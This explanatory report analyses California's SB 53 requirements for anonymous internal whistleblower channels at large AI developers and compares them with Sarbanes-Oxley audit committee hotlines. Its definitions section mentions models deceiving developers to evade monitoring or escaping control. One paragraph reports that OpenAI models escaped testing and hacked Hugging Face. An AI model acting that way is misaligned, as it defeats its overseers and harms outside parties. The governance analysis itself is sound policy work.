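# Anonymous internal reporting channels at large AI developers under California's SB 53

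## What SB 53 requires and which companies it binds

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the risk that the most powerful AI models will cause mass casualties or enormous damage. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the text requires developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to tell the state about serious incidents. A shorter part, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds to the Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2, protects employee whistleblowers. It also requires the largest developers to run a channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. The company must update each reporter monthly on what it is doing about the report, and must share the reports and its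 responses with its officers and directors every quarter.

### Which companies

SB 53 applies a compute test and then a revenue test. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model (a general-purpose model built from broad data, like those behind ChatGPT) with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a company can exceed the threshold by doing extensive further training on an older model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

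Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. The law firm Steptoe's note *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests the term could include major investors. That seems too broad for an investor with a minority stake and no control, but a start-up with a rich parent company would clearly have to add the parent's revenue to its own.

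The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the reason for two tiers. Better-resourced companies would have heavier disclosure duties, while every frontier developer would keep a baseline that includes whistleblower protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with outsized influence. The governor's expert working group had made a similar criticism. The objection has some force for anonymous reporting channels, because a developer with a dangerous model and $400 million in sales need not offer its staff one.

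SB 53 creates no register of covered companies, so each developer classifies itself and outsiders have to infer which companies are covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Google was in neither category. Its revenue was not in doubt, so its omission must have reflected what was publicly known about the compute behind its models. Anthropic was also missing, although it published a compliance framework for SB 53, which only large frontier developers are required to do.

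The short list looks out of date by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, updated its guide to these laws on 28 July 2026 and listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by SB 53 and similar laws elsewhere. METR did not specify which of the four are large frontier developers. OpenAI and Google easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, and Anthropic has in effect classified itself as a large frontier developer. Affiliates matter most for xAI, because Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, whose sales alone would put xAI over the threshold. All four are therefore probably large frontier developers and must run the channel. Any company the size of Meta or Microsoft would also qualify as soon as it began a training run above the compute threshold.

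The set of covered companies may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the Legislature should change the definitions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, Ziosi (2026) still treats which companies to cover as a design choice that California has to make.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incident

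A catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a short list:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
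- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

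If a developer's tests show that a new model can coach an untrained person through releasing a lethal pathogen, and managers intend to ship it without a safeguard, that is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. A $2 billion bank theft in which a criminal gang steers a model step by step passes the damage threshold, but LawAI concludes that attacks directed by a person fall outside the definition at any scale. It is unclear how far the gang could withdraw before its supervision stopped being "meaningful". An earlier version of the bill would have covered the theft. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that the list of covered conduct then included assisting in a cyberattack, and that the harm could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. However, the casualty threshold in that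 version was 100 people, compared with 50 in the final law.

Critics attacked the final wording from both sides because it requires employees to estimate the size of a harm that has not happened. LawAI argues that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, that the single-incident requirement excludes a model that kills hundreds through separate events, and that employees who cannot calculate such numbers will keep quiet. The trade groups complained that the standard was too subjective, since researchers working on new systems disagree about what is risky.

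SB 53's term "critical safety incident" covers four things: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) that leads to injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of a model that causes injury or death; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The first three require actual harm. The fourth does not, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. For example, stealing a model's weights counts if the thieves use the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, but not if the security team stops them before they get access.

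SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in two California codes. The Business and Professions Code version determines which incidents a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Labor Code version is used only to identify covered employees, who are entitled to use the channel. This version also covers theft of model weights that causes only property loss, so a security engineer may be a covered employee because of a type of theft that the company need not report. The Labor Code also defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, while the Business and Professions Code refers only to frontier models, so a covered employee can report a danger from one of the developer's smaller systems.

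Real events can be hard to fit into these categories. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked for a tougher version of the law, which it once opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from control. But loss of control is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, the episode would have to meet all the conditions for deception of the developer. A covered employee could still have reported it internally, because a catastrophic risk concerns what might happen in the future. Governor Newsom has since asked state agencies for recommendations on expanding incident reporting. His order of 18 September 2026 set a deadline of 16 November, according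 to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

### The duties on every frontier developer

Section 1107 of the Labor Code contains the definitions, section 1107.2 contains the exclusion for share values, and section 1107.1 contains all of a company's duties. The first duties listed there apply to all frontier developers, regardless of revenue.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The scope of that phrase is unsettled. A developer may not use any rule, policy or contract to stop these employees from disclosing information that a catastrophic risk arising from the company's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", or that the developer has violated SB 53's disclosure provisions. It also may not retaliate against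 employees who disclose such information.

The second subject, violations of the act, is easier to report because the employee doesn't have to estimate casualties. The act's disclosure rules bar all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and require them to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of assessments of their internal use of models. An employee who knows that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report a violation even if the danger looks small.

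A separate clause bars contracts that would prevent a covered employee from making disclosures under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. That older law protects all employees, but only for reports of unlawful conduct.

Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can keep a notice on display in its workplaces, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically give one to covered employees who work remotely. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they all receive and acknowledge it.

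An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show that protected activity more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case is pending, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue an order, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. It can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

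### The duties on large frontier developers

Subdivision (e) of section 1107.1 requires only large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose ...". The statute does not define "reasonable". The channel must accept reports of danger from a catastrophic risk and of violations of the disclosure rules.

The monthly update must cover the status of the company's investigation and the actions it has taken in response. The quarterly briefing must give officers and directors both the reports and the responses, but an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing does not get that material. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require a particular technology, an outside operator or a set format for the briefing.

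Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation under section 1107.1 requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI points out that someone who reports honestly on weak evidence has therefore used the channel properly, but has no claim under that section if the company identifies them and punishes them for the report.

The act has a second gap, in its list of people to whom a covered employee may safely disclose. Inside the company, the list includes people with authority over the employee and other covered employees with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem, but it does not mention the reporting channel itself. LawAI still reads the act as clearly forbidding retaliation against people who use the channel, and that was surely the intention, but a company can remove the doubt by making sure someone on the list receives every report.

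### Reporting outside the company

Covered employees do not have to use the internal channel first. Section 1107.1 equally protects those who report directly to the California Attorney General or a federal authority. They can also call the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General must maintain under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code. The Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate government body and must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review.

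It is less clear what happens after that. LawAI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. The Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports from the public but is not on the section's list of protected recipients. An employee who writes to that office is protected only by section 1102.5, and so needs a violation of law to report. By contrast, METR's guide lists Illinois's emergency management agency among the protected recipients under SB 315, a similar statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither California section protects a disclosure to the press.

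From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. It will include only employee reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so those that stay inside a company's channel will not appear in any public count.

### Why lawmakers wanted an internal route

Calls for anonymous reporting at AI companies predate SB 53. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Among other things, the signatories asked AI companies for an anonymous process through which current and former staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The governor's working group later noted that most whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal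 acts, while releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy might break no law. It suggested that lawmakers consider wider protection, perhaps on the "good faith" model used in cybersecurity. According to the committee's September analysis, the group's report also recommended internal reporting mechanisms. LawAI argues that anonymity makes retaliation harder and lets a developer fix a problem before outsiders become involved.

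The enacted law is narrower than the letter's request because its anonymous channel carries reports only to the company. It is also narrower than the July 2025 bill, which would have opened the anonymous process to every employee of a large developer and protected contractors who assess catastrophic risk. By September, the bill limited the process to covered employees and no longer protected those contractors.

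## How SB 53's channel compares with Sarbanes-Oxley audit committee hotlines

Like SB 53, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to accept anonymous reports from their own staff. This federal law on corporate accounting and governance applies to companies listed on US stock exchanges and covers concerns about their accounts. The audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's financial reporting and outside auditor, must set up the reporting procedure. Several frontier developers now have to comply with both laws, which differ on who runs the procedure and what the reporter hears back.

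### How warnings travelled inside Enron and WorldCom

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and WorldCom in July 2002, and each was the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time. An employee at each company had reported the fraud internally, and *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly 2012) describes what followed those reports.

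Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, sent the chief executive, Ken Lay, an anonymous letter about financial improprieties and then met him in person. When her supervisor, the finance chief Andrew Fastow, learned of the meeting, he tried to fire her. The human resources department asked outside lawyers whether the company could dismiss someone who had reported accounting fraud, and they answered in August 2001 that neither Texas nor federal law protected her. Enron kept Watkins but moved her to human resources.

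At WorldCom, internal investigator Cynthia Cooper uncovered fraud by the chief financial officer and reported him to the board of directors, which fired him and not her.

The two cases differed in more than the route. Cooper investigated for a living and could bring the directors a finding, while Watkins brought the chief executive a warning about work her own supervisor had led. But Congress tried to reproduce Cooper's access to people who had the power to remove the wrongdoer and no part in the fraud. Many other employees at these companies knew something and kept quiet, which the Senate's report on the legislation blamed on a "corporate code of silence". Congress responded by banning retaliation in section 806 of the act and requiring a complaint procedure in section 301.

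### What the hotline rule says

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley added section 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main statute on US stock markets. Congress told the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee fell short of certain standards, rather than ordering companies to open hotlines directly. The SEC did so through Rule 10A-3, which it published on 9 April 2003 (Rosenthal, Nussbaum and Bartolino, 2003, *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*). Most companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or by 31 October 2004 at the latest.

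Section 10A(m)(4) and Rule 10A-3(b)(3) use nearly the same words. Each audit committee must establish procedures for:

- receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints to the company about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing;
- letting employees submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously.

Anyone, including a customer or a supplier, can submit a complaint, but only employees are promised anonymity. A few commenters on the draft rule wanted to limit that promise to financial reporting staff. The SEC refused, so a warehouse worker who notices that recorded inventory doesn't exist can use the hotline anonymously. The rule also gives the committee some independence from the executives it may have to investigate. Every member must be a director who takes no other fees from the company and is not affiliated with it. The committee can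 hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

Neither provision mentions a hotline, and a web form or a postal address could satisfy both. When the SEC was writing its rule, consultants and firms that sold reporting services, along with several investors, made up most of the commenters who wanted detailed requirements. Many in this group favoured a single national model. A substantial number of other commenters wanted each audit committee to design its own procedure. The SEC agreed with them. In the release that accompanied the rule, it explained that a procedure suited to a listed company with a few employees could be quite wrong for a multinational with thousands.

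SB 53 also leaves the method open, requiring only a "reasonable" process. The SEC's argument for flexibility depends on the wide range of companies on US exchanges, but SB 53's channel requirement applies to only a handful of large developers, so the Legislature could have specified much more without burdening small companies. The better argument for the vagueness is that nobody had run a channel for catastrophic AI risk before and lawmakers did not know what would work.

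### A route around management

Moberly (2006), *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers*, gives the fullest account of why a hotline might work. The "structural model" is a legal requirement that companies give employees a standard internal channel for reporting misconduct. Moberly contrasts it with the older anti-retaliation model, which protects people only after they have spoken up.

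The argument is that independent directors are good judges of management because of their distance from the company, but they meet only a few times a year and depend on executives for information. Employees have the missing information, but in the scandals it rarely reached the board. Most of those who knew said nothing, and when someone did speak, executives and middle managers usually blocked or filtered the report.

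Information can be filtered out before it reaches the board without any conspiracy. Moberly quotes the legal scholar John Coffee, who listed several ordinary causes in 1977. Subordinates feel they owe more loyalty to senior managers than to the board. They assume that directors want only hard numbers, or that everybody already knows and the board would rather not have formal notice. Their career interests may also differ from the company's. All of these causes seem likely to apply at an AI company, perhaps especially the assumption about hard numbers, because a researcher's worry about a model is often a judgement with no agreed measurement to support it.

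A channel that runs straight to the audit committee bypasses managers. It also makes reporting an official act, so an employee who uses it is following company procedure instead of going behind a supervisor's back. In a post on the corporate governance blog theRacetotheBottom, Moberly added that studies had consistently found that employees keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen, and that a hotline sends their reports to people with both the power and a legal incentive to act.

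Moberly saw two ways the model could fail. Companies might "cheat" by setting up channels that look sound on paper but do not work. To prevent this, Moberly's 2006 article proposed publishing the number, type and outcome of complaints, and giving a limited legal safe harbour to companies whose channels verifiably worked before any wrongdoing occurred. Channels might also produce "noise", meaning so many complaints that directors could not deal with them or do the rest of their work. To prevent that, the SEC could let ethics officers or outside firms review complaints first, provided they reported to the board and not to executives.

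Moberly's case for the model rested on research into why people report wrongdoing, because the hotlines were still new. Six years later, Moberly was more sceptical of the act as a whole. Corporate officers, regulators and law enforcement agencies had ignored employees who tried to report problems in the subprime mortgage industry before the 2008 financial crisis. A reporting channel can get a warning to the board, but whether directors act on it depends on their judgement and their fear of liability for doing nothing.

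### The two regimes side by side

| | Audit committee hotline | SB 53 channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | An audit committee of independent directors | The developer; the act names no committee or officer |
| Who may report | Anyone may complain; employees may do so anonymously | Covered employees |
| Subject matter | Accounting, internal accounting controls, auditing | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 |
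| Anonymity | Confidential and anonymous submission | Anonymous disclosure; no separate duty of confidentiality |
| Feedback to the reporter | None | Monthly update on the investigation and the actions taken |
| Notice to staff | None in Rule 10A-3 | Workplace notices, or a yearly written notice that each covered employee acknowledges |
| What reaches the board | Whatever the committee's procedures provide | Reports and responses at least quarterly, to all officers and directors except any whom the reporter accuses |
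| What enforces the duty | The exchange can refuse or end the listing | Probably lawsuits by covered employees; no specific civil penalty |

SB 53 requires companies to do more for the reporter. Under Rule 10A-3, an audit committee could investigate an anonymous complaint thoroughly, never tell the employee anything, and still comply. SB 53's monthly update addresses the expectation that nothing will happen, which Moberly identified as a main cause of silence. It also obliges the company to keep a file open, because someone has to write to the reporter each month. The notice requirement helps because people cannot use a channel they have never heard of. Many listed companies already publicise their hotlines in codes of conduct, but SB 53 makes notice a legal duty, and the notice has to cover rights "under this section", which include the right to use the channel.

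SB 53's quarterly briefing requirement is also more specific than the federal rule, which sets no timetable and no minimum for how much the committee itself must read. In practice the difference may be small, since a committee responsible for a procedure will normally ask what reports have come through it.

SB 53 has weaker requirements for control of the channel. No independent director has to be responsible for the process, choose the investigators or approve the closing of a case. A developer could have its legal department run everything under the same executives who decided to release the model in question, and the board would get its information from them once a quarter. Section 301 was meant to prevent this kind of filtering. SB 53 limits it by requiring the developer to share the "disclosures and responses" in the briefing, not merely a summary that management has approved, but directors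 would still see a response only after management had settled on it. Unlike Rule 10A-3, SB 53 also doesn't give directors a budget or express authority to hire outside experts.

SB 53 withholds a report from an officer or director only if the reporter accuses that person. If an employee reports that the company ignored the results of a biological weapons test but names nobody, the chief executive who made that decision will still receive the report. The federal rule does not need such an exclusion because paid executives cannot sit on an audit committee.

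SB 53's channel is also limited because it covers fewer people than a Sarbanes-Oxley hotline. The smaller group and the high threshold for catastrophic risk should at least control the noise problem Moberly describes. Reports from a few hundred covered employees are unlikely to overwhelm a developer's directors, so the developer has less justification than a large listed company for screening reports heavily before they reach the board.

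Enforcement is weak in both regimes. Rule 10A-3 is enforced through delisting, which would hurt the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect, so an exchange is unlikely to delist a large company over a poor hotline. SB 53 has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. It applies to failures to publish or transmit documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, but the penalty provision does not mention the channel. A developer can still unintentionally make its channel subject to the penalty. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices, and if it lists the anonymous channel among them, failing to run the channel breaches the framework.

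Otherwise enforcement depends on employees. Section 1107.1 allows attorney's fees for any violation of the section, including its channel requirement, so a covered employee could probably sue a developer that had no channel or had stopped sending updates. But anonymous reporters are the people most likely to notice missing updates, and they would usually have to identify themselves to sue.

### Digital Realty and people who report only internally

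Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud, including securities fraud, to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the US Department of Labor within 180 days and can get the job back, along with lost pay and interest. The burdens of proof are the same as in SB 53. Employees who relied on this protection have often been disappointed, and Moberly blames the officials and judges who applied it during its first decade.

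The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a stronger remedy. An employee can go straight to federal court, usually has six years to sue, and can recover double the lost pay. Dodd-Frank also pays rewards to people whose information leads to large SEC penalties, while SB 53 offers no reward.

In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee must report to the SEC to qualify for Dodd-Frank's stronger remedy, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the commission. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers but not the SEC about suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him. He had also missed the 180-day deadline under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so he had no federal whistleblower remedy. A 2020 SEC rule also requires the report to the commission to be in writing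 and to come before the retaliation.

An employee who uses only the audit committee hotline is therefore protected under federal whistleblower law only by section 806. This gives a cautious employee, or the employee's lawyer, a reason to report to the SEC before, or at the same time as, reporting to the company. That weakens internal channels, since companies want the chance to fix a problem before a regulator hears of it.

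Digital Realty interprets a federal statute and does not control how courts read SB 53, which gives a covered employee the same remedy for telling a manager as for telling the Attorney General. The ruling still matters at a listed AI developer because the same facts can violate both SB 53 and federal securities law. For example, skipping a safety test promised in the published framework violates SB 53 but is not an accounting matter, so Rule 10A-3 does not cover it. If the company had also told investors that it follows its framework, an employee who discovered the skipped test might reasonably believe that the company was misleading shareholders. Section 806 could then protect an internal report, but Dodd-Frank would protect the employee only after a report to the SEC.

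### Developers that have to satisfy both

Anthropic became subject to both laws in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, stated that Nasdaq had approved the company's shares for listing. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began the next day. Until then, Anthropic had to give its staff only the SB 53 channel.

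Anthropic's filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees generally elect a majority of the directors, and a special share that gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is consequently a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. That status exempts it from needing a majority of independent directors, but not from needing an independent audit committee or a complaint procedure. Newly listed companies can fill the committee in stages, with one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days of the registration taking effect (16 February 2027 for Anthropic) and full independence within a year. They get no such grace period for the complaint procedure.

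Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, neither can be an independent member of the audit committee, but both must receive SB 53 reports every quarter unless a report accuses them.

Google's parent, Alphabet, has been listed for two decades and has long had to maintain an audit committee hotline, so SB 53 added a second duty to an existing system. Meta and Microsoft, also listed, are in the same position if they have crossed SB 53's compute threshold, though selling another developer's model does not count towards it. xAI also has a listed parent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies SpaceX as its owner, and SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

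In a corporate group, the two duties may fall on different companies. The audit committee belongs to the listed parent, while SB 53 applies to the "person" that trained the model, which could be a subsidiary. The law would then require the quarterly briefing to go to the subsidiary's officers and directors, who may all be executives of the parent. A group that wants the briefing to reach people outside management should also send it to the parent's board.

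Complying with either SB 53 or Sarbanes-Oxley does not excuse a company from the other. The California Legislature made SB 53's duties cumulative with those under other laws. The act allows a federal standard to replace a state one only for reporting critical safety incidents, so even a good audit committee hotline cannot replace SB 53's reporting channel.

A publicly listed developer can still run a single intake system, and probably should, because employees often don't know which law covers their concern. The system has to accept anonymous reports under both laws, and someone has to sort them. Accounting concerns go to the audit committee under procedures it has adopted. Reports of catastrophic risk or of SB 53 violations trigger monthly updates to the reporter and go into the quarterly briefing. It would be simplest to send updates to every reporter, since the federal rule does not forbid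 it and employees who raise accounting concerns have the same reasons to doubt that anyone is listening.

Some reports will fall under both laws. An employee might write that the finance chief hid the cost of a theft of model weights, and that the thieves could use the model in a large cyberattack. The audit committee has to treat the accounting part confidentially, while SB 53 requires the company to share the catastrophic risk part with officers as well as directors. The company can meet both requirements by removing anything that could identify the author and keeping the finance chief out of both reviews.

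The audit committee has the independence, money and authority to oversee the whole system, but companies choose its members for their knowledge of accounts, and few would be able to assess a report that a model had deceived its evaluators. A board could instead give the SB 53 channel to a separate committee of independent directors with safety expertise, with the same funding and authority to hire advisers as the audit committee. SB 53 does not require this, but it would correct the act's main weakness compared with the federal rule.

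A channel that goes only to independent directors creates a legal problem, whichever committee owns it, because outside directors may not be on SB 53's list of protected recipients. They are not employees, and whether they have "authority over" a researcher several levels below the board is open to argument. Section 806 is broader and covers reports to any person working for the employer who has authority to investigate. The developer can avoid the problem by having a covered employee with authority to investigate receive each report alongside the directors. If that investigator answers to the committee, as Moberly suggested for the first review of hotline complaints, executives still do not control what the directors see.

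## Deciding who may use the channel and notifying them of their rights

SB 53 entitles only covered employees to use the channel, but a developer may open it to more people. It can either list the covered employees, which the act does not require, or open the channel to all staff. Listing is riskier, mainly because it is not yet clear who counts as a covered employee.

### Two readings of "responsible"

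According to LawAI, the phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" could be read narrowly to mean the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risk. Read broadly, it could cover a substantial share of the company, including anyone with some responsibility for information security, since protecting model weights from theft in some sense addresses that risk. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to settle the question.

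Luskin (2025), a researcher at Princeton, calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. But Luskin lists only three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, omitting the one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. With that fourth kind included, the definition also covers the people who build and run the monitoring.

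The statute's broad verbs and its instruction that courts construe it liberally favor a wide reading of who may use the channel. But "responsible for" suggests an assigned duty, and the Legislature considered and dropped a version that opened the channel to every employee. A court would probably include security engineers and people who test or monitor models, and exclude a programmer on an ordinary product team. It is harder to guess whether a court would go by job descriptions or by the work people actually do. If it used job descriptions, a company could shrink the group by rewriting them.

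### Listing people or opening the channel

If a developer opens the channel only to its safety team and a court later adopts the broad reading, every security engineer it turned away will have had a legal right to use it. A short list also excludes people who may be the first to see a model behaving oddly, such as whoever is running the computing cluster. It weakens anonymity too, since LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote a report, especially when few people could have sent it.

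A list of who may use the channel is also hard to enforce. To keep everyone else out, the developer has to check who is reporting, and most ways of checking reveal the reporter's identity. If it doesn't check, it can't tell whether an anonymous report came from a covered employee, so the safe course is to send monthly updates on every anonymous report.

Opening the channel more widely brings in more reports unrelated to catastrophic risk. For a listed company this adds little, because it must already accept anonymous accounting concerns from any employee. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the general reporting channels and no-retaliation clause in Google's code of conduct apply to its "extended workforce" as well as to employees.

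Letting someone use the channel does not give them SB 53's protection. An employee whom SB 53 does not cover can rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, but only when reporting a violation of law. LawAI reasons that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation through the channel, because the report will reach someone with authority to discover or correct it. Neither law protects an uncovered employee, such as a recruiter, who reports a danger that breaks no law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) writes that many of the insiders who have spoken out about California's AI companies could have been lawfully fired under SB 53, some because their jobs were not covered. A developer can fill the gap by promising in its own policy not to retaliate against anyone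 who reports in good faith.

Contractors are worse off than employees because neither section covers them. LawAI notes that AI companies use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations. A contractor who works full-time for a single developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also points to California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers. Its *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* suggests that developers make sure their contractors and service providers adopt compliant practices.

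Staff at outside evaluation companies may see the same dangers as the developer's own testers. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Karl Koch, founder of the Berlin nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), said it was unclear whether these staff could use developers' internal reporting systems. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because their employers depend on the developer for future access. A developer that wants their reports has to give them access to the channel by contract.

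SB 53 does not mention former employees either. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in 2025. It would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff.

Large developers have good reason to open the channel to all employees and to contractors who do safety work. They would have to sort more reports, but they would not have to guess how a court would interpret SB 53's definition of a covered employee before deciding whose reports to accept.

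### What the notice duty requires

Every frontier developer, including one too small to need a channel, must give all covered employees "a clear notice" of their "rights and responsibilities" under section 1107.1. It must either post a notice and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. If it posts a notice, remote staff must receive the equivalent "periodically", which the act does not define.

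Some published summaries misstate the act's notice and training requirements. Greenberg Traurig lists posting, notices to new and remote staff, and yearly acknowledged notices as if the developer had to do them all, and says the notice must go to "all employees". Luskin says the act requires companies to post rights in workplaces, although a developer that chooses the yearly notice need not post anything. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide from a legal education publisher at the University of California, describes employee training as mandatory for large developers, but the act does not require it. These mistakes do little harm to a company that follows them, since it does more than the act requires. They could, however, mislead an employee who sees no poster at work into thinking the company is breaking the law.

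The posting option covers "any workplace" with no geographical limit, but LawAI reads the Labor Code as governing only employees whose contracts are under California law. On that reading, staff in a London office would probably have no rights under the section. Posting the notice there anyway takes almost no effort and will reach California staff who are visiting or on secondment.

### A developer with 4,000 staff

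A developer with 4,000 employees might have 300 who are covered on the narrow reading and 900, including those 300, on the broad reading. The status of 600 employees would then be uncertain, and the other 3,100 would almost certainly not be covered.

| | Posted notice | Yearly written notice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Display the notice in every workplace at all times; give an equivalent to new covered employees, and periodically to remote ones | Send the notice to each covered employee at least once a year; ensure that all receive and acknowledge it |
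| Narrow reading | Posters, plus individual notices to new and remote staff among the 300 | 300 acknowledgements |
| Broad reading | The same posters, plus individual notices to new and remote staff among the 900 | 900 acknowledgements |
| Records that would prove it | Dated photographs and a log of checks at each office; joining records; copies of messages to remote staff | The staff list on the day of sending; the text; a dated acknowledgement from each person; reminders |
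| What breaks it | An office with no notice, or a new or remote employee the company missed | One missing acknowledgement |

The act does not specify what records a developer must keep. CEB recommends detailed logs of complaints and investigations. Logging notices also makes sense, because a company accused of failing to inform someone will want to show the date it gave notice.

If the developer chooses the yearly notice, sends it to the 300 and collects 300 acknowledgements, its records will look complete. But if a court later adopts the broad reading, two thirds of its covered employees will have received no notice. If the developer instead writes to all 900 and 882 acknowledge the notice, it is still in breach on the broad reading, because the act requires acknowledgement from all of them. The other 18 may be on parental leave or ignoring the email.

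Posters make classification errors less important, because those of the 600 who work in an office can read them however they have been classified. The developer only has to track new and remote staff individually. But a poster is poor evidence that anybody read it. It is sensible to use both posters and the yearly message, since the posters satisfy the act even if some acknowledgements never arrive, and the message reaches people who ignore the posters.

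The developer should treat the 600 as covered for both the notice and access to the channel, which means sending 600 more messages a year. If it leaves them out, a security engineer who might well have the right to report would hear nothing and would probably assume the channel is for other people. The developer could also commit in writing to treat all 900 as covered if a dispute arises. A court would still apply the statutory definition, but the company would find it awkward to argue that an employee was not covered after telling them they were.

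Sending the notice to all 4,000 is even simpler. The developer can use it to inform the other 3,100 that they may report violations of law under section 1102.5, and then needs its list of 900 only to know whose acknowledgements to follow up on.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

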